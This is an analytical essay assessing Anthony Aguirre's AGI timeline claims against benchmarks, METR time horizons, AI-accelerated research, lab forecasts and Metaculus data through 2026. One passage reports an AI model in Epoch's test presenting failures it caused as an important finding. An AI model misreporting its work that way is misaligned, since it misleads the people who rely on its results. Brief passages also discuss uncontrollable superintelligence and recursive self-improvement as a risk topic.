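# Keep the Future Human on how soon AGI could arrive

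## What Aguirre has said about timing, 2023 to 2026

*Keep the Future Human* is a long essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, dated 5 March 2025. AGI has no agreed definition, but it usually means AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work. Aguirre wants governments to stop anyone from building it, and he thinks they must act quickly because he expects it within years rather than decades if development continues as it is. People who work on AI call such estimates timelines, and the most useful ones give the probability that AGI will arrive by a given date. Aguirre has been publishing on when AGI could arrive since November 2023, and his timeline has become firmer since then, though he has seldom put numbers on it.

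Aguirre is a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and executive director of the Future of Life Institute, according to the biography that accompanies his interview in Clearer Thinking's *AI: Autonomous or controllable?* (2025). The institute is a nonprofit that makes grants, runs educational programs and lobbies governments to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change. The figures he gives for AGI's arrival come from Metaculus, a website he co-founded that collects and combines many people's forecasts on precisely worded questions. In the interview he called it "the gold standard in predicting platforms", but said that nobody knows how accurate its AI forecasts will be, only that almost nobody will find better ones elsewhere. A founder's praise warrants some caution, but that claim is reasonable for a large pool of scored forecasters.

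Aguirre states on the *Keep the Future Human* website that the opinions are his own and not the Institute's official position, though he considers the two compatible. His main demand is that humanity "close the gates" to AI that is at once smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose. He wants people to build what he calls Tool AI instead, which can be very capable as long as people can still control it. He proposes legal limits on computing power, tougher liability for developers and regulation that tightens with the level of risk. He allows that people might choose to build stronger AI later, once they know how to do it safely.

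### What counts as AGI

A date for AGI means little without a definition, and Aguirre dislikes the usual one, "human-level AI". People differ so much in any given kind of mental work that there is no single human level. Intelligence also has many dimensions, and current systems are already far above people on some and well below on others. He therefore treats general-purpose AI as something that exists now, and distinguishes levels of capability along what he regards as a continuum.

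| Level | Aguirre's label | What such a system does | His examples in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-competitive | "Weak" AGI | Performs tasks at average human level, sometimes above it | OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 |
| Expert-competitive | "Partial" AGI | Performs most tasks at human expert level, with significant but limited autonomy | Possibly OpenAI's o3 with added tools and software, in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences |
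| Full AGI | "Full" AGI | Performs roughly all human intellectual work autonomously, at or beyond expert level, and learns efficiently | None |
| Superintelligence | Highly superhuman AI | Far surpasses people in every domain, including groups of experts working together | None |

The steps between these levels are large. Aguirre compares a human-competitive system to a smart but limited temp worker. An expert-competitive one would do work that an employer could count on, with only the occasional stupid mistake. He describes full AGI as the ten most knowledgeable and competent people the reader knows of, merged into one tireless worker who speaks a hundred languages and costs less than the minimum wage. Such a system could run a company or do original research without help. Aguirre's *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), which later became *Keep the Future Human*, has included this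 definition since its March 2025 revision, along with the warning that full AGI is a very high threshold. No human meets it, and he writes that the nearest comparison is a large collection of top experts with their abilities combined. Superintelligence is further off still and would mean, at a bare minimum, many such AGIs working together at a hundred times human speed.

So by Aguirre's own definitions, AGI in the weak sense existed in March 2025, but nothing close to full AGI did. Other people's definitions fall somewhere in between. He quotes OpenAI's, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" is much less than his "roughly all", so OpenAI could meet its own definition some time before anyone met his.

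Aguirre also reads AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence. By autonomy he means acting without much human oversight, by generality the breadth of what a system can take on, and by intelligence how well it does the work. Plenty of machines have one or two of these. A self-driving car is autonomous but does only one thing. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person could, but that is all it does. The chatbots of early 2025 were general and fairly intelligent, but they returned control to the user after each answer. Aguirre considered the full combination unique to humans, and this combination, more than intelligence alone, would let a company replace a worker outright. If generality is mostly achieved and intelligence is rising quickly, the arrival of AGI depends largely on when AI becomes autonomous enough to be trusted with long and complicated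 work.

### The same paper in 2023, 2024 and 2025

The first version, dated 17 November 2023, hardly uses the term AGI. It refers instead to "superhuman general-purpose AI", which Aguirre later used as a synonym for full AGI, so the versions are about the same kind of system. He began from the premise that expert-competitive and superhuman systems could arrive in a time "as short as a few years". Further on, he asked how far away each was and answered, "We simply don't know."

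Those two statements are compatible, because Aguirre could say how soon AGI might arrive while declining to say how soon it probably would. In 2023 he ranked three predictions by confidence, without putting a year on any of them. Given known techniques, enough computation and perhaps better algorithms, he thought it near certain that developers could train systems better than typical people across a wide variety of tasks. He thought it very likely that such systems would beat experts at some of those tasks, and quite likely that generally superhuman systems would follow soon after.

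The case rested mainly on computing power. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had taken an estimated 10^25 FLOP or so to train, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. By Aguirre's figures, the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 100 million in ten years. He suggested that another tenfold increase might matter as much as the difference between a three-year-old and a thirty-year-old, or between a bear and a human, going by their numbers of neurons. He did not turn this into a date, but a factor of 100 million in ten years is a little over sixfold a year, and at that rate a tenfold step takes about fifteen months. Anyone who accepted both the trend and the comparison would have had to expect something dramatic by early 2025. The comparison is weak, however, because the 2023 paper does not establish that ten times the training compute does for a neural network what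 growing up does for a child, and Aguirre wrote only that it "could".

In the September 2024 revision he still wrote "We don't know", but he had begun to cite other people's forecasts.

By March 2025 the tone was different. In Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary* Aguirre called the evidence for short timelines strong. The belief that smarter-than-human AGI is decades away, he wrote, is "simply no longer tenable to the vast majority of experts in the field". What remained in dispute was how many months or years it would take. He gave five reasons:

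- Computing power reliably buys capability, and companies were on course to buy orders of magnitude more of it.
- The companies and their leaders expected AGI within a few years, and they had information that the public lacked.
- Forecasters with good records, on Metaculus, gave it a 25% chance within one to two years and a 50% chance within two to five.
- The largest companies had turned their resources to autonomy, the main thing missing.
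- AI was doing more and more of the work of improving AI.

Aguirre qualified this in several places. He writes "AGI (by some definition)" both when he reports what company leaders believe and when he gives the Metaculus figures. This is candid, but it leaves a gap in the argument, because a few lines later he drops the qualification and draws a conclusion about "smarter-than-human AGI". On his own scale, AGI by some definition could mean the weak kind, which he thought already existed, while the AGI he wants to prevent is the full kind. Evidence that people expect weak AGI soon is only indirect evidence about when full AGI will arrive. This objection doesn't apply to his points about computing power, autonomy and AI-assisted research, which concern the direction and speed of progress however AGI is defined, but those points don't yield a number of years either. Aguirre also names no survey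 to support his claim about the vast majority of experts.

He also made the forecast conditional. He describes the disagreement as being about how long AGI will take "if we stay on this course". The condition matters because the essay's whole purpose is to get governments to change course. Aguirre's timeline would be wrong if AGI came late without government caps on the computing power available to developers, but not if such caps caused the delay.

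The body of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* contains less about dates than its summary suggests. The contents page points to chapters 5 to 7 for the reasons AGI might come soon, and chapter 4 ends by asking how close AGI and superintelligence are. Chapter 5, *At the threshold*, has the same title as the section of the 2023 paper in which he admitted to not knowing. The chapter omits that admission but gives no date. Aguirre goes through the test scores of recent models, lists the abilities they still lacked, and estimates how likely each is to come from more computing power, other known techniques or new ones. He attaches no years to these estimates. His subtitle, which describes the path to AGI as seeming "shockingly short and predictable", doesn't give a date either, since a path that needs few inventions can still take a long time.

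Aguirre hedges most plainly in this chapter when he writes, "There could still be surprises," and grants that some core mental abilities might turn out to be beyond current techniques. But by his estimate companies were spending several times what the Apollo program cost and tens of times what the Manhattan Project did, and they were employing thousands of the best technical people in the world, so "We should not bet on failure." He knows that researchers promised a great deal in the 1960s and 1980s and that both waves of optimism ended in disappointment. He thinks this wave is different because its systems already outperform people in many domains and have a large commercial market. That seems a fair reason to expect continued progress but a weaker reason to expect any particular pace, because money speeds up known tasks far more reliably than it produces missing ideas.

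### Statements since March 2025

A week after the essay appeared, Aguirre discussed it on the podcast of his own organization, the Future of Life Institute. The notes to the episode, *Keep the Future Human* (2025), describe the companies as likely to succeed in building AGI "soon, possibly within years". This is the show's wording rather than a quotation from Aguirre, and it is slightly softer than his own summary.

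He was more specific about what was missing in the Clearer Thinking interview, released on 31 July 2025. He remarked that people say AGI is far away, but "obviously we have artificial intelligence that is ...". He said developers had largely solved generality but not autonomy, except in very narrow systems, and he gave no year for when they would. The closest he came to a dated prediction was about forecasting, his other field, where he expected AI to be about as accurate as Metaculus "if not now, very soon". His biggest fear was that the present trajectory would continue, with AI intensifying an economy that already pursues simple targets such as engagement and revenue. Sudden runaway self-improvement also worried him a lot, but less. His biggest fear does not depend on full AGI, so it would still apply if AGI took longer to arrive.

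Aguirre's next major essay, *Control Inversion*, was out by mid-November 2025, when Jack Clark (2025) described it as new in *Import AI 435*, a newsletter on AI research. Its subtitle begins *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power*, and it is about whether people could control a superintelligence at all. Its discussion of timing concerns a later stage than AGI's arrival. In the summary, Aguirre argues that the step from AGI to superintelligence would go "much faster than commonly assumed", because even a modestly superhuman system would have several concrete ways to improve itself. One chapter is titled "Superintelligence is closer than it may appear". He also concludes that developers are far closer to building superintelligence than to knowing how to control it.

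Aguirre had already suggested a quick second step in 2023, when he called it "very likely a short step" from broadly expert-level AI to highly superhuman AI, since merely running many such systems in parallel at high speed might be enough. He was more reserved in March 2025. *Keep the Future Human* includes a table of the feedback loops through which AI speeds up its own development. These range from building data centers, which takes years, to AI systems devising better ways of working together, which might take hours or weeks. For the last and most drastic loop, in which AGI improves itself without human help, he listed the timescale as "Unknown". By November he was arguing that most people overestimate how long this would take. If he is right, the date of full AGI matters even more than the essay implied, because little time would be left afterward to correct a mistake. None of this indicates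 when full AGI will arrive, and the summary of *Control Inversion* gives no year for it.

*Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*, his latest interview, came out on 2 December 2026, again on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. No newer date or probability for AGI from Aguirre has turned up between the essay and that interview. His most recent figures are therefore the ones he took from Metaculus in March 2025. Forecasters there gave a 25% chance of AGI in one to two years, the earliest period in those figures, which ends in March 2027.

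## The capability evidence of March 2025 and what has happened since

Aguirre took his dates from Metaculus but also had his own reasons for expecting AGI soon. AI improved as developers gave it more computing power, companies were spending enormous sums on it, and AI was passing one difficult test after another. He also listed what AI still could not do and argued that existing or known techniques would probably supply most of the missing abilities. The trends have continued since March 2025, some faster than before, but his list supports a short timeline less strongly than he suggested.

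### Computing power, money and test scores

For a given AI system design, more training compute reliably improves scores on precisely defined measures, such as how accurately the system predicts the next word of a text. The effect on less precisely defined abilities, such as planning, is harder to predict. Aguirre wrote in *Close the Gates*, the September 2024 revision of his first paper, that larger models would almost certainly gain abilities that smaller ones lacked, but that nobody could easily tell in advance which ones. This is a good reason to expect AI to improve, but it doesn't help much in predicting when AGI will arrive.

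By March 2025 developers could improve a model's answers by using more compute for inference, the running of a finished model, as well as for training. OpenAI's o1 and o3 did this by working through a problem at length before answering. Aguirre estimated that o3 used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each question of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that a competent person solves in 10 to 100 seconds each. Matching that person's speed would take around 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly 30,000 times what the original GPT-4 needed to produce text at the speed of human thought.

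Aguirre weakens his comparison with the Apollo program by describing spending that was mostly still to come as the "present effort". Apollo cost about $250 billion in 2020 dollars, and the Manhattan Project less than a tenth of that. For AI, *Keep the Future Human* relies on a Goldman Sachs projection of a trillion dollars for data centers "over the next few years", enough to pay for four Apollo programs.

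In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre reported scores of 56% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 78% for o1 and 88% for o3 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which human experts average 70%. o3 reportedly scored 25% on FrontierMath, a set of problems that the research group Epoch AI designed to challenge elite mathematicians. Scores of 27% and 35% were also claimed on Humanity's Last Exam, named for its creator's suspicion that AI would soon beat people at any meaningful test. Aguirre thought it quite unlikely that any individual person could score that high.

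All of these tests consist of questions with definite answers, and a system can answer hard questions without being able to do a job. Aguirre acknowledged that most systems could not carry out complex plans requiring high accuracy, and that such weaknesses had slowed their adoption. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) add in *We tried to automate Epoch* that test designers usually choose tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train AI for the test. High scores were therefore good evidence of progress but much weaker evidence that AI was close to replacing experts.

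### The missing capabilities

Aguirre's table of missing capabilities lists 15 things that people did better than the AI systems of mid-2024. The figures below are his own estimates of the probability, in percent, that developers would bring each capability to human level by scaling up their existing methods, by adding known techniques, or only by inventing new ones.

| Capability | September 2024 | March 2025 |
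|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 10/85/5 | 95/5/5 |
| Planning | 30/65/5 | 10/85/5 |
| Truth-grounding (not making things up) | 30/65/5 | 30/65/5 |
| Flexible problem-solving | 20/70/10 | 15/75/10 |
| Learning and memory | 5/75/20 | 5/80/15 |
| Abstraction and recursion | 30/40/30 | 30/50/20 |
| World models | 20/50/30 | 20/50/30 |
| Agency | 5/90/5 | 5/90/5 |
| Self-direction | 40/40/20 | 40/45/15 |
| Self-reference | 70/10/20 | 70/15/15 |
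| Self-awareness | 20/50/30 | 20/55/25 |
| Embodied intelligence | 5/85/10 | 5/85/10 |
| Multi-sense processing | 30/60/10 | 30/60/10 |
| Originality | 50/30/20 | 50/40/10 |
| Sentience | 5/10/85 | 5/10/85 |

Aguirre's estimate for reasoning changed most. In September 2024 he gave 85% odds that it would come from known techniques. Six months later he considered it "essentially solved" and assigned 95% to scaling, though his new figures add up to 105%, presumably by mistake. The progress had come from training models to reason at length, which was arguably a known technique that developers then scaled up. If so, his original forecast was good, and the change mostly reflects how quickly the technique became standard. His estimates for other capabilities changed less. His odds that AI would need a new technique fell for six capabilities and rose for none.

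Aguirre concluded from this table that "we are quite on-track" for broadly above-human intelligence with existing or known techniques. He did not combine the odds himself, so the following calculation is not his. It leaves out sentience, because he doubts that powerful AI needs it. Thirteen capabilities remain besides learning and memory. Aguirre gives reasoning a 95% chance of needing no new technique, world models (a person's constantly updated picture of how things work) a 70% chance, and so on. If the 13 were independent, the chance that none of them needs a new technique would be the product of these figures, or about 16%. If they depended on one another as strongly as possible, the chance would equal the lowest figure, which is the 70% for world models. Including learning and memory lowers the first result to 14% and leaves the second unchanged. The September 2024 odds give 10% and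 70%.

By Aguirre's odds, the chance that developers can close every gap without a new idea is between one in six and seven in ten. The description "quite on-track" fits the top of that range but not the bottom.

Aguirre gives two replies in the notes to the table. The first is that the capabilities are not independent, since they typically improve together. That is plausible for systems that learned all their skills through the same training, and it raises the answer toward 70%, but no higher. The second is that AI may not need every capability on the list, particularly if its job is to advance AI research. Dropping self-direction, self-reference, self-awareness and embodied intelligence, for example, would raise the 16% to about 33%. But this does little to raise the estimate for full AGI, because when Aguirre describes what a general autonomous agent would need, he names every capability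 in the table except reasoning and sentience.

The better defense of his timeline is that a new technique might not take long to find. Thousands of well-paid researchers are looking for one, increasingly with AI's help. The table gives no evidence of how quickly they will succeed. Aguirre's percentages in nearly every row also add up to exactly 100%, which leaves no chance that those capabilities never arrive.

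### Autonomy and the length of tasks

Aguirre regarded autonomy as the main thing missing in 2025, and he explained in a footnote that it is hard because errors accumulate over a long task. Getting 20 steps right in a row half the time requires about 97% reliability on each step. At 90% per step, the chance of finishing falls to 12%.

By the same arithmetic, autonomy could arrive quickly. A system that is 99% reliable per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% reliable has the same chance of completing almost 700. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the feasible task about ten times longer, so a seemingly small gain in reliability could turn an assistant that needs constant checking into one that works alone for a day. Real work is more forgiving than this calculation, because people and AI systems can both notice and correct mistakes.

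METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures something close to this. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the AI completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization pays professionals to do software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI on each task six times, fits a curve of the AI's success rate against the human times, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

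In March 2025, when Aguirre published his essay, the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, and they estimate the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. At that rate, one hour would have grown to only about eight by November 2026.

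The two ends of that comparison come from different sets of tasks. METR had too few long tasks to measure the newest models, even after it increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 in January 2026. It warned in May that results above 16 hours were unreliable, and the 27-hour figure comes from newer, harder tasks. The estimates are also noisy. According to Cotra, who works at METR, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

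Outside statisticians have mostly found the trend more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Growth through that range was therefore easier than it looked, which casts doubt on how impressive the earlier gains were. However, the growth since March 2025 began above 30 minutes, where longer tasks really are harder.

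The more serious doubt is about the kind of work the horizon covers. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and are suitable for a new hire who knows nothing about the project. METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. A 50% success rate is also a low standard. If an AI were equally likely to make a fatal error at every point in a task, a horizon of 27 hours at 50% reliability would be only about 23 minutes at 99%. This is a rough illustration, since METR publishes no 99% figure, but it suggests that a 27-hour horizon is far from the unsupervised work Aguirre had in mind.

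METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because developers train AI by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which is hard to do for skills like choosing a research direction. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability since 2024, but cautioned that it may not extend to work that is harder to check.

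### AI that speeds up AI research

Aguirre's last reason was that AI helps to build better AI, through a series of increasingly fast feedback loops. In March 2025 he considered two of these loops, data center construction and model development, well underway. In the second, people take one to two years to make a new system with AI's help. AI had just begun to generate training data, a loop that takes months, and developers had run only early experiments in which AI built its own software tools, a loop that takes days or weeks. He described the final stage, in which AGI improves itself, as "Not yet possible".

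The best test of this so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's data on its models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

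This is what Aguirre's model-development stage would look like if it sped up, with people still leading the research but AI shortening it. Doubling the pace halves the time to any given level of capability, so the finding bears directly on timelines, unlike most benchmark scores. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that a simple extrapolation puts the final stage less than a year away. That would require AI to take over the parts of research it does badly today, including designing useful experiments, and the assessment doesn't show that it has started to do so.

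The size of the effect is also uncertain. Mowshowitz puts it at about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Lorica reports results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and only 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. METR says that Anthropic, citing the risk of helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central estimate.

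Some support also comes from Anthropic, which reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, provided the new code is as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even if he is right, doubling output would not necessarily double progress, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments.

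### What AI still cannot do

Paid work is a harder test than most benchmarks. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues tested AI agents on real freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

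A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is strong evidence for Aguirre's view that autonomy was coming quickly, and against the complaint that AI improves only on exam questions. But Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on nearly three projects in five. Aguirre defines expert-competitive AI as AI that does most tasks at expert level, so by this measure the best public model had not reached even that stage, let alone full AGI.

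Epoch AI tried AI on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results as it would an employee's. In October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met the easier requirements, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these submissions from a person, so the score doesn't mean that AI was 65% of the way to doing the job. In one experiment GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. But Epoch had to remove a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

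Epoch repeated the exercise in November 2026 with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better human work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Such a large gap between models with similar benchmark results is a good reason to discount benchmarks, the kind of evidence Aguirre relied on most in 2025. He defined full AGI as matching experts at roughly all intellectual work, and the best public models could not yet match them at one small research organization.

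## Lab leaders, Metaculus and other forecasts, 2025 to 2026

Aguirre saw test scores and growing budgets as reasons to expect AGI soon, but for a date he relied on company leaders, Metaculus and what he took to be the view of most experts. He reported the early Metaculus dates fairly but left out the late ones. He was wrong about what most experts believed, although many of those experts have since turned out to have underestimated the pace of progress.

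### The company leaders

In January 2025 the heads of three leading AI companies expected AGI soon. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that his company knew how to build it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of the next few years, summed up all three as predicting AGI within five years.

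Aguirre took these predictions seriously because the companies know things the public doesn't, and some already had their next generation of systems. Anthropic's redactions in METR's 2026 assessment support this point. But knowing how good an unreleased model is helps a leader predict the next year much more than it helps them predict how long it will take to find whatever is still missing for AGI.

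The leaders also have money at stake. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre describes the companies as chasing a large share of the world's $100 trillion annual output by automating human labor. He uses this to explain why they are racing but never considers that it might also bias their forecasts, even though an early date for AGI helps a company raise money. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, the nonprofit career adviser 80,000 Hours describes company leaders as selected for optimism and inclined to hype, but also as among the most accurate about recent progress. It expects AI progress to take longer than they say, though perhaps only by a few years.

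AI company leaders have a fairly good short-term forecasting record. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared many people's forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that company leaders were almost the only group to expect too much, and only by a little. Events they predicted for six months ahead tended to happen in six to 18 months. If their longer forecasts were off by the same factor, "two to five years" would mean two to 15 years.

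Not all of the lab leaders' later statements predicted earlier dates. In October 2025, TechCrunch reported that Altman said OpenAI would have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, which is a narrower goal than AGI. Anthropic predicted what it calls powerful AI by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research tried to make that prediction precise enough to test and gave it about a 6% chance. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, Amodei moved his timeline later between 2025 and 2026.

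### The Metaculus figures

Counting from March 2025, Aguirre gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by a date between March 2026 and March 2027, and a 50% chance by a date between March 2027 and March 2030. These ranges mostly reflect the gap between two Metaculus questions, which Aguirre calls "weak" and "full" AGI, rather than uncertainty.

On questions like these, each forecaster enters a probability for every possible date. Metaculus combines the forecasts, giving recent ones more weight, and publishes a median and quartiles. Under the combined forecast, there is a 25% chance the event happens before the lower quartile and a 25% chance it happens after the upper one.

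Both questions ask when a single AI system will pass four tests. For weak AGI it must:

- pass a fairly easy Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person;
- get 90% on a set of common-sense puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- score as well as the 75th percentile of students on the math section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam;
- explore all of the first level of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

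To count as full AGI, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose the machine. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the question, the judges can also exchange images and audio files with it. The system must also assemble a complicated model car with robotic hands, average 90% on a broad academic exam with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems on its first try.

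Aguirre's figures match the forecasts of the time well. In December 2024, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was December 2026, a little under two years after the essay. In late February 2025, the median for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030, just over five years after the essay. The early end of his range was slightly cautious, since the lower quartile for weak AGI was about six months away.

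Aguirre did not mention that the same forecasters gave a 25% chance that full AGI would arrive after April 2038. He had included the late dates in September 2024, in a footnote to the words "We don't know." The footnote gave the middle half of the forecast as 2025 to 2031 for weak AGI and 2026 to 2038 for full AGI. Six months later the range for full AGI was practically the same, but he presented its early half as strong evidence for short timelines.

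| Date of forecast | Weak AGI: lower quartile, median, upper quartile | Full AGI: lower quartile, median, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 (Aguirre's footnote) | 2025, not given, 2031 | 2026, not given, 2038 |
| December 2024 | Sep 2025, Dec 2026, Oct 2029 | Jul 2027, Jan 2032, Apr 2043 |
| February 2025 | – | Oct 2026, Apr 2030, Apr 2038 |
| October 2025 | Median Oct 2027 | Oct 2028, Jun 2033, Jun 2045 |
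| June 2026 | Nov 2026, Jun 2028, Mar 2032 | – |
| Second half of 2026 | Sep 2026, Sep 2027, Nov 2029 | Mar 2028, Nov 2030, Oct 2036 |

The timing of the essay also helped Aguirre's case, because he happened to quote the Metaculus forecast near a low point. In December 2024 the median for full AGI was seven years away. Forecasters then brought the date forward by almost two years in about two months, and by October 2025 they had pushed it back three years to June 2033, nearly eight years away. Swings this large show that the forecasters don't know the date to within a few years.

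The median forecast for weak AGI also stayed two years away for a year and a half. In December 2024 it was December 2026, in October 2025 it was October 2027, and in June 2026, according to Metaculus, it was June 2028. It moved closer only later in 2026.

Both questions were still open in the latest Metaculus figures, so March 2026, the earliest date in Aguirre's range, had passed without even weak AGI as Metaculus defines it. This doesn't refute a 25% forecast, which should fail three times out of four. The current median for full AGI is about seven months later than it was just before the essay, but well over a year has passed, so forecasters now expect a shorter wait. The lower quartile has moved 17 months later, to March 2028, and the upper quartile has moved a year and a half earlier, so forecasters consider both very early and very late arrival less likely than before, with the larger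 drop for very late arrival.

### How much the Metaculus forecasts show

The two questions are a poor match for the AGI Aguirre wants to prevent. 80,000 Hours points out that the criteria for the full AGI question include nothing about long projects or new scientific ideas, so an AI could meet them and still be unable to do most remote jobs. It also considers the criteria too strict in one way, because robotics lags and an AI might transform research long before it could build a model car. Since Aguirre's full AGI does roughly all human intellectual work, it would probably come later than a system that passed the four tests, unless robotics delayed the model car test past that point.

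The weak question is even less relevant to Aguirre's argument, because he thought AI had already reached something like that level. Blockchain News relays a February 2026 post in which Wharton professor Ethan Mollick judged that AI had met all of the four weak criteria except the Atari game. If so, the forecast partly depends on when someone tests a single system on all four.

Anyone can open a Metaculus account and answer, though Aguirre calls the forecasters "Expert predictors with proven track-records". Some of the 1,499 people who had forecast full AGI by February 2025 surely had excellent records, but many would not have been experts in AI or forecasting. 80,000 Hours adds that they seem unusually interested in AI, which could bias the result toward early dates.

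The best reply is that a crowd can be accurate even if most of its members are not experts. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that Metaculus forecasts have done well on near-term political and economic events, but doubts that this skill carries over to something unprecedented and years away. The history of the AGI forecast supports that doubt, because the median was 50 years away as recently as 2020.

A good general forecasting record may not help much in predicting AI progress. In 2022, 33 superforecasters, people with outstanding records on political questions, gave only a 25% chance that full AGI, as Metaculus defines it, would arrive by the late 2040s. Some of their other predictions, about growth in training compute, have already proved wrong. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did. People who expected AGI early have done better. Epoch AI's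 *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a group in which half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The group's median forecasts for tests of AI research skills were mostly right. Aguirre exaggerated the forecasters' credentials, but this is only a weak reason to think AGI is further away than they predicted.

Aguirre also doesn't mention in the essay that he co-founded Metaculus. The site credits the weak question only to "Anthony", who may well be him. He should have disclosed this connection, though it hardly affects the forecast, since anyone can check the figures and more than a thousand other people contributed to them.

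### What AI experts believed

The weakest part of Aguirre's case is his claim that the vast majority of experts no longer thought AGI could be decades away. It is contradicted by the largest survey available at the time, in which the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of published AI researchers in late 2023 when AI would be better than humans at every task. According to 80,000 Hours, the median answer was a 25% chance by the early 2030s and a 50% chance by 2047. Since 2047 is 22 years after the essay, "decades away" was close to the typical expert's best guess.

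There are reasons not to rely too much on that date. The researchers answered before AI companies had trained models to reason at length, and the median had already moved 13 years earlier since the 2022 survey. Their answers were also inconsistent. When AI Impacts asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, they gave much later dates, even though an occupation is made up of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main problems with expert surveys. It also warns that the researchers who respond may be more optimistic about AI than the field as a whole, which would make the field's true median later than the survey's.

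AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers again in December 2024, three months before Aguirre published. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. As Todd notes, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Aguirre was therefore mistaken about what experts thought, but the experts were wrong on this question by almost three decades. Their forecasts were probably least accurate for mathematics, because its answers are easy to check, so this error doesn't show that they were equally wrong about other skills.

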